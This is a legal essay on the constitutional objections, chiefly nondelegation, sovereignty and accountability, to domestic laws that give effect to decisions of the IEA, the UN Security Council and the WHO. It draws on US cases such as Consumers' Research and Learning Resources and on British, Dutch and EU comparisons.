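# Constitutional objections to domestic laws that follow international bodies' decisions

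## How decisions of the IEA, the Security Council and the WHO reach domestic law

Many countries have laws whose effect depends on the decisions of an international body, meaning an organisation or council that states set up by agreement and that can keep making decisions after the agreement comes into force. Three such bodies come up most often in the legal argument. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in Paris after the 1973 oil embargo, can find that supplies have fallen so far that its members must cut consumption and share the remainder. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions against a government, a company or a named person. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency. Legislators and regulators in the United States, Britain, New Zealand and elsewhere have written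 such decisions into domestic law, so that an IEA finding can give a President power over oil companies, or a Security Council vote can give a minister power over bank accounts.

Critics say that domestic laws that follow international bodies' decisions give away legislative power, surrender sovereignty, or leave nobody answerable to voters. American courts and scholars have debated these objections at greatest length, and the debate now also applies to proposals for an international body that could order developers to stop training a large AI model. Much of it depends on how a decision gets from the international body to the person who has to obey it, and who acts on it along the way.

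### Binding a state without binding its courts

A state can owe a duty under international law that its own courts will not enforce. This is routine in a *dualist* system, where international and domestic law are separate and a treaty does not change anyone's rights at home until a domestic act, normally a statute, gives it effect. In Britain, the standard example, ministers make treaties, but only Parliament can turn them into law that courts apply. In a *monist* system, international and domestic law form a single legal order, and courts apply treaties directly. Few constitutions are purely dualist or purely monist.

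The Netherlands comes closer to monism than most countries. Article 93 of its constitution gives force, upon publication, to provisions of treaties and of "resolutions by international institutions" that can be "binding on all persons by virtue of their contents". Under Article 94, a Dutch court must not apply a statute where it conflicts with such a provision. Because Article 93 covers resolutions as well as treaties, a decision that an international body takes decades after ratification can enter Dutch law without a new vote in parliament. Dutch judges apply the wording about contents by asking whether a provision is definite enough to serve as a rule for individuals, and resolutions that instruct governments to do something often fail that test. The Dutch government relies on European Union regulations and its Sanctions Act of 1977 for sanctions.

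The United States lies somewhere in between. Article VI of its Constitution ranks treaties with federal statutes as "the supreme Law of the Land", but since 1829 the Supreme Court has separated *self-executing* treaties, which courts apply as law without a statute, from treaties that need Congress to act first. Whether a body's later decisions under a treaty also count as law is a separate question. John Harrison's *International Adjudicators and Judicial Independence* sets out the simplest argument that they do, at least for international courts: the treaty is law and authorises the court to decide, so the decision is law, just as an agency's regulation is law when a statute authorises it. Harrison, a law professor at Virginia, rejects this argument because it would also let Congress give a panel of environmental law professors final authority over the Clean Air Act, which almost no American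 lawyer thinks it could do. He sides with Curtis Bradley, a leading scholar of American foreign relations law, who holds that bodies given powers by treaty can generally bind the United States only in international law.

American courts have mostly taken the same approach. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), the plaintiffs wanted to stop federal officials from dealing with South Africa over seal furs from Namibia, which South Africa was occupying in defiance of the Security Council. The appeals court in Washington was willing to assume that the Council's resolution bound the United States, but it dismissed the claim because the resolution gave citizens no rights that a court could enforce without a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

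### Fixed commitments and delegations

The constitutional objections arise when states agree to accept whatever somebody decides later. They do not reach specific promises between states, because a legislature that approves the treaty can read those in full first. Bradley and Kelley (2008) make this distinction in *The Concept of International Delegation*. They define an international delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to decide matters or to act, and separate it from mere commitments, in which states only promise to behave in certain ways.

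In the United Nations treaty series text of the IEA's founding treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program of 1974, Article 2 commits each member to hold enough oil to last at least 60 days with no net imports. It also delegates to the Governing Board, on which every member sits, the choice of the date from which the requirement would rise to 90 days. This delegation is narrow because the members had already agreed on the number of days.

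Bradley and Kelley define delegation broadly. Their definition excludes, or nearly excludes, a G7 summit, because the governments have granted the group no authority in advance. It also excludes a conference that merely drafts a treaty. It includes a body that can only make recommendations, and they treat the binding force of a body's decisions as affecting the degree of delegation, not its existence. Edward Swaine, whose narrower definition they cite, would reserve the term for authority that can have some legal effect. The choice of definition matters for the WHO because its recommendations are not binding.

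They also count the Security Council as a delegation by all UN members. States off the Council clearly delegate to it, and so do the ten elected members, because the Council can act over their objection. The five permanent members each have a veto, but they too have given the Council a role in authorising actions such as the use of force. The United States' veto arguably limits how much it delegates, but only before a resolution passes. Once a sanctions resolution without an expiry date has passed, lifting it takes another resolution, which any other permanent member can veto.

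### Four kinds of domestic link

Most international decisions need domestic law to take effect within a country. Their effect on citizens therefore depends on the domestic link, meaning the words in a statute or regulation that connect domestic law to the decision. There are four kinds of link.

Under an *automatic* link, the decision becomes law without any national act. The Dutch articles can work this way, and EU regulations always do, in every member state.

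A *mandatory* link obliges an official to carry out the decision, which does not itself become domestic law. The US Controlled Substances Act contains such a link. When certain international drug treaties require control of a substance, the Attorney General "shall issue an order" controlling it, without the scientific findings otherwise required. A UN commission adds substances to the treaty lists by vote, so its votes can trigger this duty, although the Attorney General still chooses the schedule, which determines the level of control.

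A *discretionary* link gives an official the power to carry out the decision but does not require him to use it. With a *trigger*, the legislature writes the rule in advance, and an outside event or finding activates it. A trigger concerns what brings a rule into effect, and the other links concern what happens next, so one provision can combine a trigger with another link. For example, a Security Council decision may activate a power that the President is free not to use.

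Each way for Congress to give these decisions domestic effect has a drawback. Kristina Daugirdas describes three in *Bradley Book Symposium*, an online exchange about a book by Bradley. Congress could pass a new statute for each decision, which would keep it in control but put the country in breach whenever it failed to act. It could instead commit the country in advance to carrying out everything a given body decides. Critics answer that this only moves the delegation problem into the statute, and a federal appeals court agreed with them in a case about the ozone treaty, wrongly in Daugirdas's view. Or Congress could authorise the executive to act without requiring it to, as it did in the oil and sanctions statutes. This addresses the concern about transferring power abroad but strengthens the President relative to Congress.

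### Oil-sharing at the IEA

The IEA sits within the OECD, a group of industrial economies, whose Council created the agency by a decision. Article 4 of that decision, in the IEA's own copy, lets the agency's Governing Board take decisions "binding upon Participating Countries" except where the rules provide otherwise.

Under Articles 12 to 24 of the Agreement, a finding by the Secretariat, the IEA's permanent staff, triggers oil-sharing by default. The Secretariat makes this finding when the group as a whole has lost, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil equal to at least 7 per cent of its normal consumption. A committee of government representatives meets within 48 hours to check the data and reports within another 48. The Governing Board then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to decide. Unless a special majority votes to stop the measures, apply only some of them or change the timetable,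 they are confirmed and members have 15 days to put them into effect. A staff finding can therefore become a binding duty in about eight days without any vote in favour, and no single country can prevent it.

Each country must cut its oil consumption by 7 per cent, or by 10 per cent if the shortfall reaches 12 per cent, and must share oil with other members. The Agreement gives each country a "supply right", which is roughly its reduced consumption minus what it should be drawing from its emergency reserves. A country with more oil than its supply right owes the difference to countries with less. A separate trigger applies when one member loses a large part of its supply and the others do not.

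In American law, all this creates only an international duty. To let the President meet it, Congress enacted section 6271 of title 42 of the U.S. Code (*International oil allocations*). The President "may, by rule, require" companies that produce, transport, refine, distribute or store petroleum to "take such action as he determines to be necessary for implementation of the obligations" in question. He decides whether to act and what is necessary. He must send the rule to Congress with a finding that the Agreement requires it, and the rule lapses within 12 months. If a President did nothing, the United States would be in breach, but American oil companies would have no legal duty under the Agreement to supply oil.

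The law on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's store of crude oil, comes closer to making an IEA decision a trigger. Under *Drawdown and sale of petroleum products* (2023), also in the U.S. Code, officials may make a normal sale from the reserve only if the President finds that it is required by a severe supply interruption or by "obligations of the United States under the international energy program". An IEA decision can therefore supply one of the two grounds for opening the reserve, but the President must still make the finding. A document from The American Presidency Project shows that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the President found, on the Secretary of Energy's advice, that a sale was "required by U.S. obligations" under the program. IEA members had agreed on a joint release without using the 7 per cent procedure.

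For other kinds of shortage, the same section lets the Secretary sell up to 30 million barrels over no more than 60 days, but only after finding that the sale will not impair the country's ability to meet its IEA obligations.

New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* gives ministers powers to carry out the country's IEA obligations, and it defines the Agreement to include the 1974 text "and any amendment of that Agreement". Lawyers call this dynamic incorporation, because the domestic law changes whenever the outside text does. Congress came close to the opposite, static incorporation. The American definition covers the Agreement as the United States signed it in 1974 and includes later amendments only if they bring in a new member or are technical or clerical. An IEA treaty amendment could therefore expand a New Zealand minister's powers without new legislation, whereas an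 American President would have to go back to Congress.

### Sanctions at the Security Council

Security Council decisions carry more legal force than anything the IEA or the WHO can issue. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Once the Council determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, it can decide under Article 41 on measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations, and call on members to apply them. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Its decisions bind every UN member, including states that had no seat or voted against it, but members may decline to do what the Council only urges or recommends.

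In December 1945, Congress authorized the President to carry out Security Council sanctions through section 5 of the UN Participation Act, now codified in the U.S. Code as *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*. Whenever the Council calls on the United States to apply measures it has decided on under Article 41, "the President may, to the extent necessary to apply such measures", investigate, regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications with the target, notwithstanding any other law.

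The Council's decision gives the President a power he did not previously have under this Act, and limits him to what is necessary to apply the measures. An American who trades with the target breaks this law only after the President, or somebody acting for him, has issued an order, because the Council's decision prohibits nothing by itself. For many arms embargoes, a cabinet department acts for him under an executive order, printed below the section in the U.S. Code, which authorises the Secretaries of State and Commerce to make the rules for arms embargoes that the Council mandates.

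Britain followed a few months later with the United Nations Act 1946. When the Council calls on the British government to apply measures under Article 41, section 1 allows the monarch to make "such provision as appears to Him necessary or expedient" for applying them effectively. The monarch does this by Order in Council, which is legislation that ministers write and the monarch approves. The American law also grants discretion once the Council has acted, but the British discretion is broader. "Expedient" is a less demanding test than "necessary", and the words "as appears to Him" leave the assessment to ministers, who can create criminal offences in the Order without a vote in Parliament. The UK Supreme Court limited this power in *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), when it struck down Orders under which the Treasury had frozen suspects' assets. For sanctions, ministers now mostly use the Sanctions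 and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018.

### Health emergencies at the WHO

The WHO has the weakest powers of the three, but the American rule that refers to it has provoked a lawsuit by two states. The International Health Regulations, a 2005 instrument to which nearly every state is a party, define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. *PHEIC*, a glossary entry from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains that the Director-General decides whether an event qualifies and must convene a committee of experts. The committee only advises, and in July 2022 the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox although more of its members opposed the step than supported it.

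When the WHO declares an emergency, it also issues temporary recommendations, for instance on border screening or travel. The Regulations define these as non-binding advice, so a declaration does not require any state to quarantine people. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

American regulators nonetheless gave the declaration a place in their own rules. In January 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a definition of "public health emergency" for the quarantine powers of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The government's running online text, eCFR's *Interstate Quarantine*, lists five alternatives in section 70.1 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An event counts if the CDC Director determines that it has certain dangerous features, or if the HHS Secretary has declared an emergency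 over it. It also counts if someone has notified the WHO of it as a possible international emergency, if it is one "determined by the Director-General of the World Health Organization" to be an international emergency, or if the Director-General has issued recommendations about it.

Meeting the definition of a public health emergency has only a limited effect on the power to detain people under section 70.6. The Director "may authorize" the detention of someone whom officials reasonably believe to be infected with a disease that the President has listed by executive order. The person must be in a "qualifying stage" of the disease, and must be about to cross a state line or be likely to infect people who may. Anyone already contagious is in a qualifying stage. People who may be incubating the disease and cannot yet pass it on are in one only if the disease would be likely to cause a public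 health emergency once it spread. A WHO declaration can therefore help to allow the detention of this second group, but only for a disease the President has already listed. The Director must still make a finding about the individual and choose to act.

In July 2022 fifteen state attorneys general asked HHS to delete the three WHO clauses. Their *Petition for Rulemaking*, from the Oklahoma Attorney General's Office, combines the main objections. It argues that Congress never authorised the department to hand this determination to anyone, and that Congress approved American membership of the WHO in 1948 on the understanding that nothing in the WHO's constitution committed the country to any particular legislation. It also argues that voters can hold a President responsible for his officers' choices but cannot hold the WHO responsible. On this view, delegation abroad takes authority from the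 people entirely, whereas delegation within the country moves it among bodies that answer to the same people.

The petitioners' best example is the clause on notifications. Under it, a foreign government could satisfy an American legal definition by reporting a novel strain of influenza, without any decision by the WHO.

The petitioners also anticipated the reply that a WHO determination cannot by itself lead to detention, because the disease must also be on the President's list. They argued that an agency may not let an outsider decide even one required element of a decision. They are partly right about the text. The Director never needs a WHO determination, because he can always make his own under the first clause, but a WHO determination is enough to satisfy that one element, and a future Director could rely on it. HHS had said in 2017 that it would continue to make its own independent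 decisions, and the petitioners asked why it then needed the clauses. HHS refused the petition, answering that the references to the WHO tell the public which circumstances HHS may consider.

Texas and Oklahoma then sued, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the case without ruling on the substance. In the court's *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (18 August 2023), Judge Terry Means held that the states lacked standing because they had not shown the concrete injury that a plaintiff needs before a federal court will hear a case. He gave them the leniency that states receive on standing, but the harm they feared would occur only if the government declared an emergency through one of the WHO clauses, used its quarantine power on that basis alone, and so burdened the states' residents. The government had never relied solely on those clauses, and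 the states had no evidence that it had. A win would also have done little for them, since the government could still order a quarantine under the two remaining definitions.

One footnote in the opinion gives both sides some support. The judge accepted, as the parties did, that the WHO "can solely make such a determination", meaning that its determination alone is enough to establish an emergency under the definition. He added that no quarantine order follows automatically, because other statutes and regulations leave that decision to HHS and the CDC.

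The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so Texas could bring the claim again, and expressed no view on whether the clauses are proper. America First Legal, which represented Texas, lists the dismissal as the result. The clauses are still in force. The eCFR text of 9 July 2026 contains all five alternatives, with no amendment since 2017, although HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) records that the government rejected the WHO's latest changes to the Regulations.

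In American law, a WHO declaration directly satisfies a clause of a federal regulation, even though it binds no state. Security Council decisions bind every state but have no effect on an American until the President or his delegate issues an order. In both cases, as with the IEA, a federal official has to act before a private person faces any duty or restraint. Most of these laws require a domestic official to act before an international body's decision affects citizens. The exceptions, such as EU regulations and the Dutch articles, rest on unusually explicit constitutional or treaty text.

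The nondelegation objection is that a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to someone else. It has most force where domestic law follows the international decision automatically or must be changed to match it. The sovereignty objection is that outsiders should not settle what a nation's law requires, even if a domestic official signs the order. The accountability objection is that voters who dislike the outcome cannot remove the people who decided it, and the official they can remove may blame a body abroad.

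## The nondelegation objection: may a legislature give its power to an international body?

The nondelegation argument against laws that follow international decisions has three premises. First, the constitution gives the power to make law to the legislature, which may not pass it on. Second, a statute that binds citizens to a body's future decisions passes on part of that power. Third, an international body is a worse recipient than a domestic agency, so a grant that Congress could lawfully make to an agency may be unlawful when made to an international body. American judges accept the first premise, but over the past century they have almost never found that a statute gave lawmaking power away. The objection therefore depends heavily on whether it matters that the recipient is international, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

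### Why Congress may not pass its power on

Article I of the US Constitution places "[a]ll legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress but does not expressly forbid Congress to delegate them. Lawyers infer the ban, usually from the idea that Congress is itself a delegate. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), an article in the Cato Institute's yearly review of the Supreme Court, traces this idea to John Locke. On its account, the people gave lawmaking power to the legislature, which may not delegate it again without their consent. The legal scholar Gary Lawson, who has developed the argument at length, prefers to call the ban a rule against subdelegation. Taken strictly, the argument rules out a grant of legislative power to a federal agency as much as a grant to the WHO.

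Some legal historians doubt that the founders knew of a nondelegation rule. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argued in 2021 that they did not, and early statutes offer some evidence for this view. An act of 1794, for example, let the President impose trade embargoes "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". Defenders of the rule reply that many of these early grants of power concerned foreign trade or government benefits, not the ordinary conduct of citizens at home.

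In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that legislative power belongs to Congress alone. The six in the majority and the three in dissent disagreed about when Congress has given that power away.

### How much guidance a statute must contain

The Court's test dates from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a case about a law that told the President to adjust tariffs until they equalised American and foreign production costs. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress does not hand over legislative power if its statute contains an "intelligible principle" that the recipient must follow. Judges applying the test look for a general policy and limits on the authority granted. They also ask whether a court or a member of the public could tell if the recipient had exceeded that authority. Congress must give more guidance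 when it grants more power. It may let an agency define a "country elevator" for grain with almost no instruction, but it must say more when the agency's rules will affect the whole economy.

The U.S. Supreme Court has struck down very few statutes for delegating too much legislative power. It rejected two delegations in 1935, one on oil shipments and one that let the President approve codes of conduct for entire industries, and none since. It has upheld instructions as loose as to regulate in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

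The reasoning behind this leniency depends on who receives the power. In a separate opinion in *Consumers' Research*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that a President who fills gaps in a statute that gives him proper guidance is using the "executive Power" he already has under Article II of the Constitution, so Congress has not given him any legislative power. An international body has no power under Article II. If it makes rules that bind Americans, a critic can argue that it must be using either Congress's power or the President's, and that it is entitled to neither. Defenders can point to Taft's phrase "the person or body authorized" to act, which does not require that body to belong to the executive branch. But Taft was writing about a President, so the phrase is weak support for giving power to an international body.

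Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a much stricter test in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). The Court upheld, by five votes to three, a law that required sex offenders to register and let the Attorney General decide whether and how to apply that duty to people convicted before the law passed. Gorsuch would have let Congress leave only three kinds of task to others: filling in the details of a policy Congress has already set, finding the facts on which a rule depends, and doing work that overlaps with powers the Constitution already gives them, as it often does for the President in foreign affairs. He cared most about whether Congress had made the policy judgments itself.

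For a while this view seemed likely to become law. Clarke (2026), in *Clarke on Justice Gorsuch Meeting the Moment*, recalls that Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined the dissent, that Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that he wanted to reconsider the old test, and that Kavanaugh, newly appointed, took no part. Together, their votes and that of the dissent's author would have made a majority.

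That majority did not form in *Consumers' Research*, which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies must pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into the fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage each quarter, and it rose from 25.2 per cent in the quarter that the challengers contested to nearly 37 per cent by 2025. The challengers argued that the payments were taxes and that Congress must set a numerical limit on any tax, such as a rate or a cap. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices including Roberts and Kavanaugh, refused to create a special rule for taxes. The statute required the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for the programmes, which she read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Congress had also named the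 beneficiaries and limited the subsidies to services that were essential, affordable and already common in American homes.

Gorsuch dissented again, this time joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that the statute failed even the lenient test, because a power as great as taxation requires much tighter limits. He did not rely on his *Gundy* proposal because the challengers had not asked the Court to adopt it.

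Under the current test, the American statute on oil allocations is probably safe, because it ties the President to obligations in an agreement whose text Congress had before it. The UN Participation Act is a closer case. When Congress authorised sanctions, it named no country, no goods and no time limit. It gave the President a policy of applying what the Security Council decides, and told him to go no further than necessary. "Necessary" works much like "sufficient" in the telephone statute, but Congress described the telephone programmes itself, while the Council chooses the sanctions later. I think a court following *Consumers' Research* would still uphold the Act. Gorsuch's question about who made the policy judgment is harder to answer, since the Council decides whom to punish and how. The Act's best defence under his test is that the President has foreign-affairs powers of his own.

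### Whether the recipient matters

Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, has argued since 2000 that delegating power to an international body raises a more serious constitutional problem than delegating it to a federal agency. When Congress empowers an agency, the power stays inside the federal government. The President appoints the agency's leaders, Congress funds it and can summon its officials, and federal courts review what it does. An international body is outside all of these controls. The United States may have a vote there, and sometimes a veto, but it cannot dismiss the other members' representatives or summon them before a Senate committee. Ku wants courts to apply a stricter nondelegation doctrine to such bodies and to give their decisions domestic force only where Congress has asked for this with exceptional clarity.

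Kavanaugh's opinion in *Consumers' Research* gives Ku some indirect support. Kavanaugh is comfortable with broad grants to the President, because voters can hold a President responsible, but not with grants to independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss. He suggested that the Court could let the President remove those officials at will, or could apply a more stringent nondelegation doctrine to their agencies, perhaps requiring Congress to approve their rules first. Kavanaugh was not discussing international bodies, but his concern applies more strongly to them than to any American agency. The Court cannot give a President power to dismiss the Director-General of the WHO, so only the stricter doctrine would be available.

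Edward Swaine answered Ku in the *Columbia Law Review* in 2004. He argued that the nondelegation doctrine and the Constitution's division of power have the same purpose, which is to keep any part of the national government from accumulating too much power. Because a grant to an international body disperses power, while a grant to an agency adds to the executive's, the international grant may serve that purpose better than the domestic grants that courts routinely uphold.

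This reply is ingenious, but it depends on who represents the country abroad, and the President's appointees cast the American vote at the Security Council and on the IEA's Governing Board. An administration that wants a measure Congress has refused may be able to get friendly governments to adopt it internationally, which would then give the administration an international duty to carry it out. In that case the grant has indirectly enlarged presidential power. Swaine's argument is strongest where the body can and does outvote the United States, which is also where Ku's complaint about control is most serious.

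*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, defines international delegations as grants that let an international entity create obligations with the force of American law. It argues that courts should judge these grants as they judge grants to agencies. Most would then pass easily because they are narrow. In *Medellín*, for instance, the power at issue was to interpret a treaty article that already spelled out when police must notify a foreign prisoner's consulate. The note concedes that some treaties might fail even this test, such as those that let a body amend its own founding treaty without every member's consent and without any limit on the changes.

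The note also describes a drawback of a stricter rule. When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, they could not agree in advance on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes, so they left the exemptions to later meetings of the parties. Without that option, they might not have reached any agreement on the pesticide. The appeals court's 2006 ruling on the ozone treaty concerned these exemptions.

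Daugirdas, a critic of that ruling, sides with the note. But the note argues mainly from welfare, and it admits that the Constitution is not merely a charter for maximising welfare. Someone who believes that the people never allowed Congress to appoint a sub-delegate will not change his mind on learning that sub-delegates are useful. The note does establish that breadth cannot justify a special rule for international bodies, because many domestic grants are broader. Critics need a reason based on who receives the power, and Ku's point about control is the best one they have.

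### Agency, private party or neither

American law has a separate, stricter rule for delegating power to people outside the government. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private persons whose interests may be "adverse to the interests of others". Congress then rewrote the scheme so that boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

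The challengers in *Consumers' Research* also relied on *Carter Coal*. A private non-profit company owned by an association of carriers runs the telephone fund. Each quarter it estimates what the programmes will cost and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts, and these figures determine what every carrier pays. If the FCC does nothing within 14 days of announcing the rate, its rules treat the rate as approved. The challengers said the company's figures could therefore take effect without real approval and that the FCC hardly ever changed them.

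Kagan rejected both points. The FCC reviews the figures before it announces a rate, so the 14 days are only a last chance to change its mind. The rubber-stamping charge failed because the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given". She also relied on the FCC's wider control of the company. The FCC appoints the company's directors, approves its budget, forbids it to make policy, and decides afresh any appeal against its actions.

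An international body has none of these marks of subordination. No federal agency appoints its governing board or hears appeals from its decisions, and it often exists solely to make policy. If its decisions bound Americans directly, a comparison with the telephone company could not justify the arrangement. But Kagan's reasoning about consent helps statutes that require an American official to act first. On that reasoning, a President's approval would not be a sham merely because he had approved every sanctions resolution the Council ever passed. Mandatory links, such as the one in the drug-scheduling law, do not get the same help, because an official who "shall" issue an order cannot reject the recommendation, whereas the agency in *Sunshine Anthracite* could.

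The appeals court in the same case had ruled that a broad grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's heavy reliance on a private company could together be unconstitutional, even if each was lawful alone. Kagan, writing for the Court, held that two lawful arrangements of this kind do not add up to an unlawful one. The same answer would apply to an objection to the UN Participation Act that combined the breadth of the President's authority with his reliance on the Security Council.

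Whether *Carter Coal* covers international bodies at all is uncertain. Kagan described the private nondelegation doctrine as a ban on letting "non-governmental entities" govern. The Security Council consists of governments, so in the ordinary sense it is not private. In 2015, however, the Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, counted as part of the government for this purpose, though its statute said otherwise, because federal officials chose most of its board and supervised its work. An international body would fail that test of federal control. But it would also be odd to treat an international body like the coal companies in *Carter Coal*, because its members have public duties. Still, some of those members compete with the United States and might gain from a decision that burdened American firms, which is close to what troubled the Court in that case.

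Courts have occasionally considered delegations to governments outside the federal government. In *United States v. Mazurie* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to give an Indian tribe control over liquor sales on its reservation, even by non-Indians. The Court held that the limits on delegation were looser because the tribe already had its own authority over the subject. The case shows that a lawful recipient need not belong to the executive branch, but it gives little support for delegations to the IEA or the WHO, which have only the authority that states have given them.

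A rule about agencies is less favourable to international bodies. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may not delegate its decisions to outsiders, whether "private or sovereign", without affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The rule threatens provisions like the WHO clauses in the quarantine regulations, where HHS brought in the outside body on its own initiative. It does not restrain Congress, which could remove the threat by authorising such clauses in a statute.

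Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately that she doubted the private nondelegation doctrine exists, since nothing in the Constitution's text seems to bar private delegations as such. If she is right, critics could not rely on *Carter Coal* for a rule against delegating to foreign recipients and would have to derive one from the separation of powers.

### The foreign-affairs exception

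Defenders of these statutes can also argue that the nondelegation doctrine is weaker, or absent, in foreign affairs. The main authority is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The government charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had given away its legislative power. The Court upheld the law a year after it had struck down two domestic delegations. Justice George Sutherland wrote that power over external affairs had passed from the British Crown straight to the national government and did not depend on the Constitution's grants of power. He concluded that Congress could give the President discretion that would be unacceptable "were domestic affairs alone involved".

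For decades, historians have attacked Sutherland's account of the founding, pointing out that the individual states exercised some foreign powers after independence and that the Constitution lists such powers one by one. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to adopt his broadest claims about the President and noted that they had not been necessary to decide *Curtiss-Wright*. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith argued in 2024 that the supposed exception is a narrower qualification, which applies where "a statutory authorization relates to an independent presidential power".

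Trade has been particularly disputed because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns for free markets, cites Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman for the view that trade law moved over several decades from domestic economic policy into foreign affairs. Courts and officials then treated wide presidential discretion over trade as natural.

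That was the background to the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" imports during an emergency that he declares. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. On 20 February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Court decided the case by interpreting the statute, not by applying the nondelegation doctrine, but several justices discussed delegation over foreign commerce.

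| Justices | Does the Act allow tariffs? | Position on foreign affairs and delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Barrett | No | The President needs clear authority from Congress for so large a power, even though tariffs affect foreign relations |
| Gorsuch | No | Agrees, and adds that the President gets extra latitude only where he has constitutional powers of his own |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The ordinary reading of the Act decides the case, so there is no need to apply a special rule for major powers |
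| Kavanaugh, Alito | Yes | Congress may delegate more freely to the President in foreign affairs and over tariffs |
| Thomas | Yes | Joins Kavanaugh, and adds that the nondelegation doctrine does not cover power over foreign commerce |

Roberts applied the *major questions doctrine*, a rule of interpretation under which judges will not read vague statutory words as granting a power of great economic or political significance. The government wanted an exception for foreign affairs. Roberts answered that such an exception "makes little sense when it comes to tariffs", because the President has no peacetime tariff power of his own. He left open what the rule should be for other foreign-affairs powers. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of his opinion. Three justices would have recognised the exception, and the other three did not need to decide.

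Gorsuch went further in his concurrence, reading *Curtiss-Wright* as an ordinary case about a statute that gave the President clear guidance. The statute covered one class of goods and two countries, and it required the President to make a finding about peace and consult other governments in the Americas. Gorsuch accepted that the nondelegation doctrine may have less force where Congress and the President share a power, as they do over the armed forces, but he saw no reason to relax it for a power that belongs to Congress alone.

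Thomas would relax the limit on delegation much more. His dissent, as Reason (2026) quotes it, denies that "the power to regulate external affairs" is part of the "core legislative power". In his view, the only power the Constitution forbids Congress to delegate is the power to make rules on when the government may take someone's life, liberty or property. He considers importing goods a privilege, so the ban doesn't cover it. Gorsuch replied that Article I lists all of Congress's powers together and calls them all legislative, and that James Madison and Alexander Hamilton described them the same way. He also warned that Congress might never recover a power it had given away, since a President can veto the bill that would take it back.

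None of these opinions says that Congress may delegate to a foreign decision-maker, and most of their reasoning does not extend to one. Gorsuch allows latitude because the President has Article II powers, which an international body lacks. Kavanaugh's version covers more subjects but has the same basis. In *Consumers' Research* he attributed the doctrine's "even more limited role" in foreign policy to the President's constitutional responsibilities, and he also worried about handing power to people whom no elected official controls. Thomas's theory offers the most support for delegating to an international body, because it depends on the kind of power and not on who receives it. But it would cover a ban on imports far more easily than a ban on what an American company does at home with its own property.

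A defender could argue that the international body falls within the President's powers because the President negotiates the treaty that creates it and instructs the American delegate. A decision that the United States supported could then count as the product of the President's diplomacy. The argument is plausible for a Security Council resolution, which cannot pass over an American veto. It fails for an IEA finding that takes effect because the United States lacked the votes to stop it. The exception gives the most reliable protection at a later stage, when the President decides for himself whether to carry out the body's decision.

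### The European Union's version of the rule

A comparable rule in European law began with a scheme much like the American telephone fund. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, made steel producers pay a levy that subsidised imported scrap metal, and left two private-law bodies in Brussels to run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment, and the Community's Court of Justice annulled it in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, which would shift responsibility for policy to someone else. The High Authority had kept a right to refuse approval of the bodies' decisions, but the judges did not think this gave it enough control. *Meroni* is stricter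 than *Sunshine Anthracite*, under which an agency's power to reject a proposal weighs heavily in favour of upholding the scheme.

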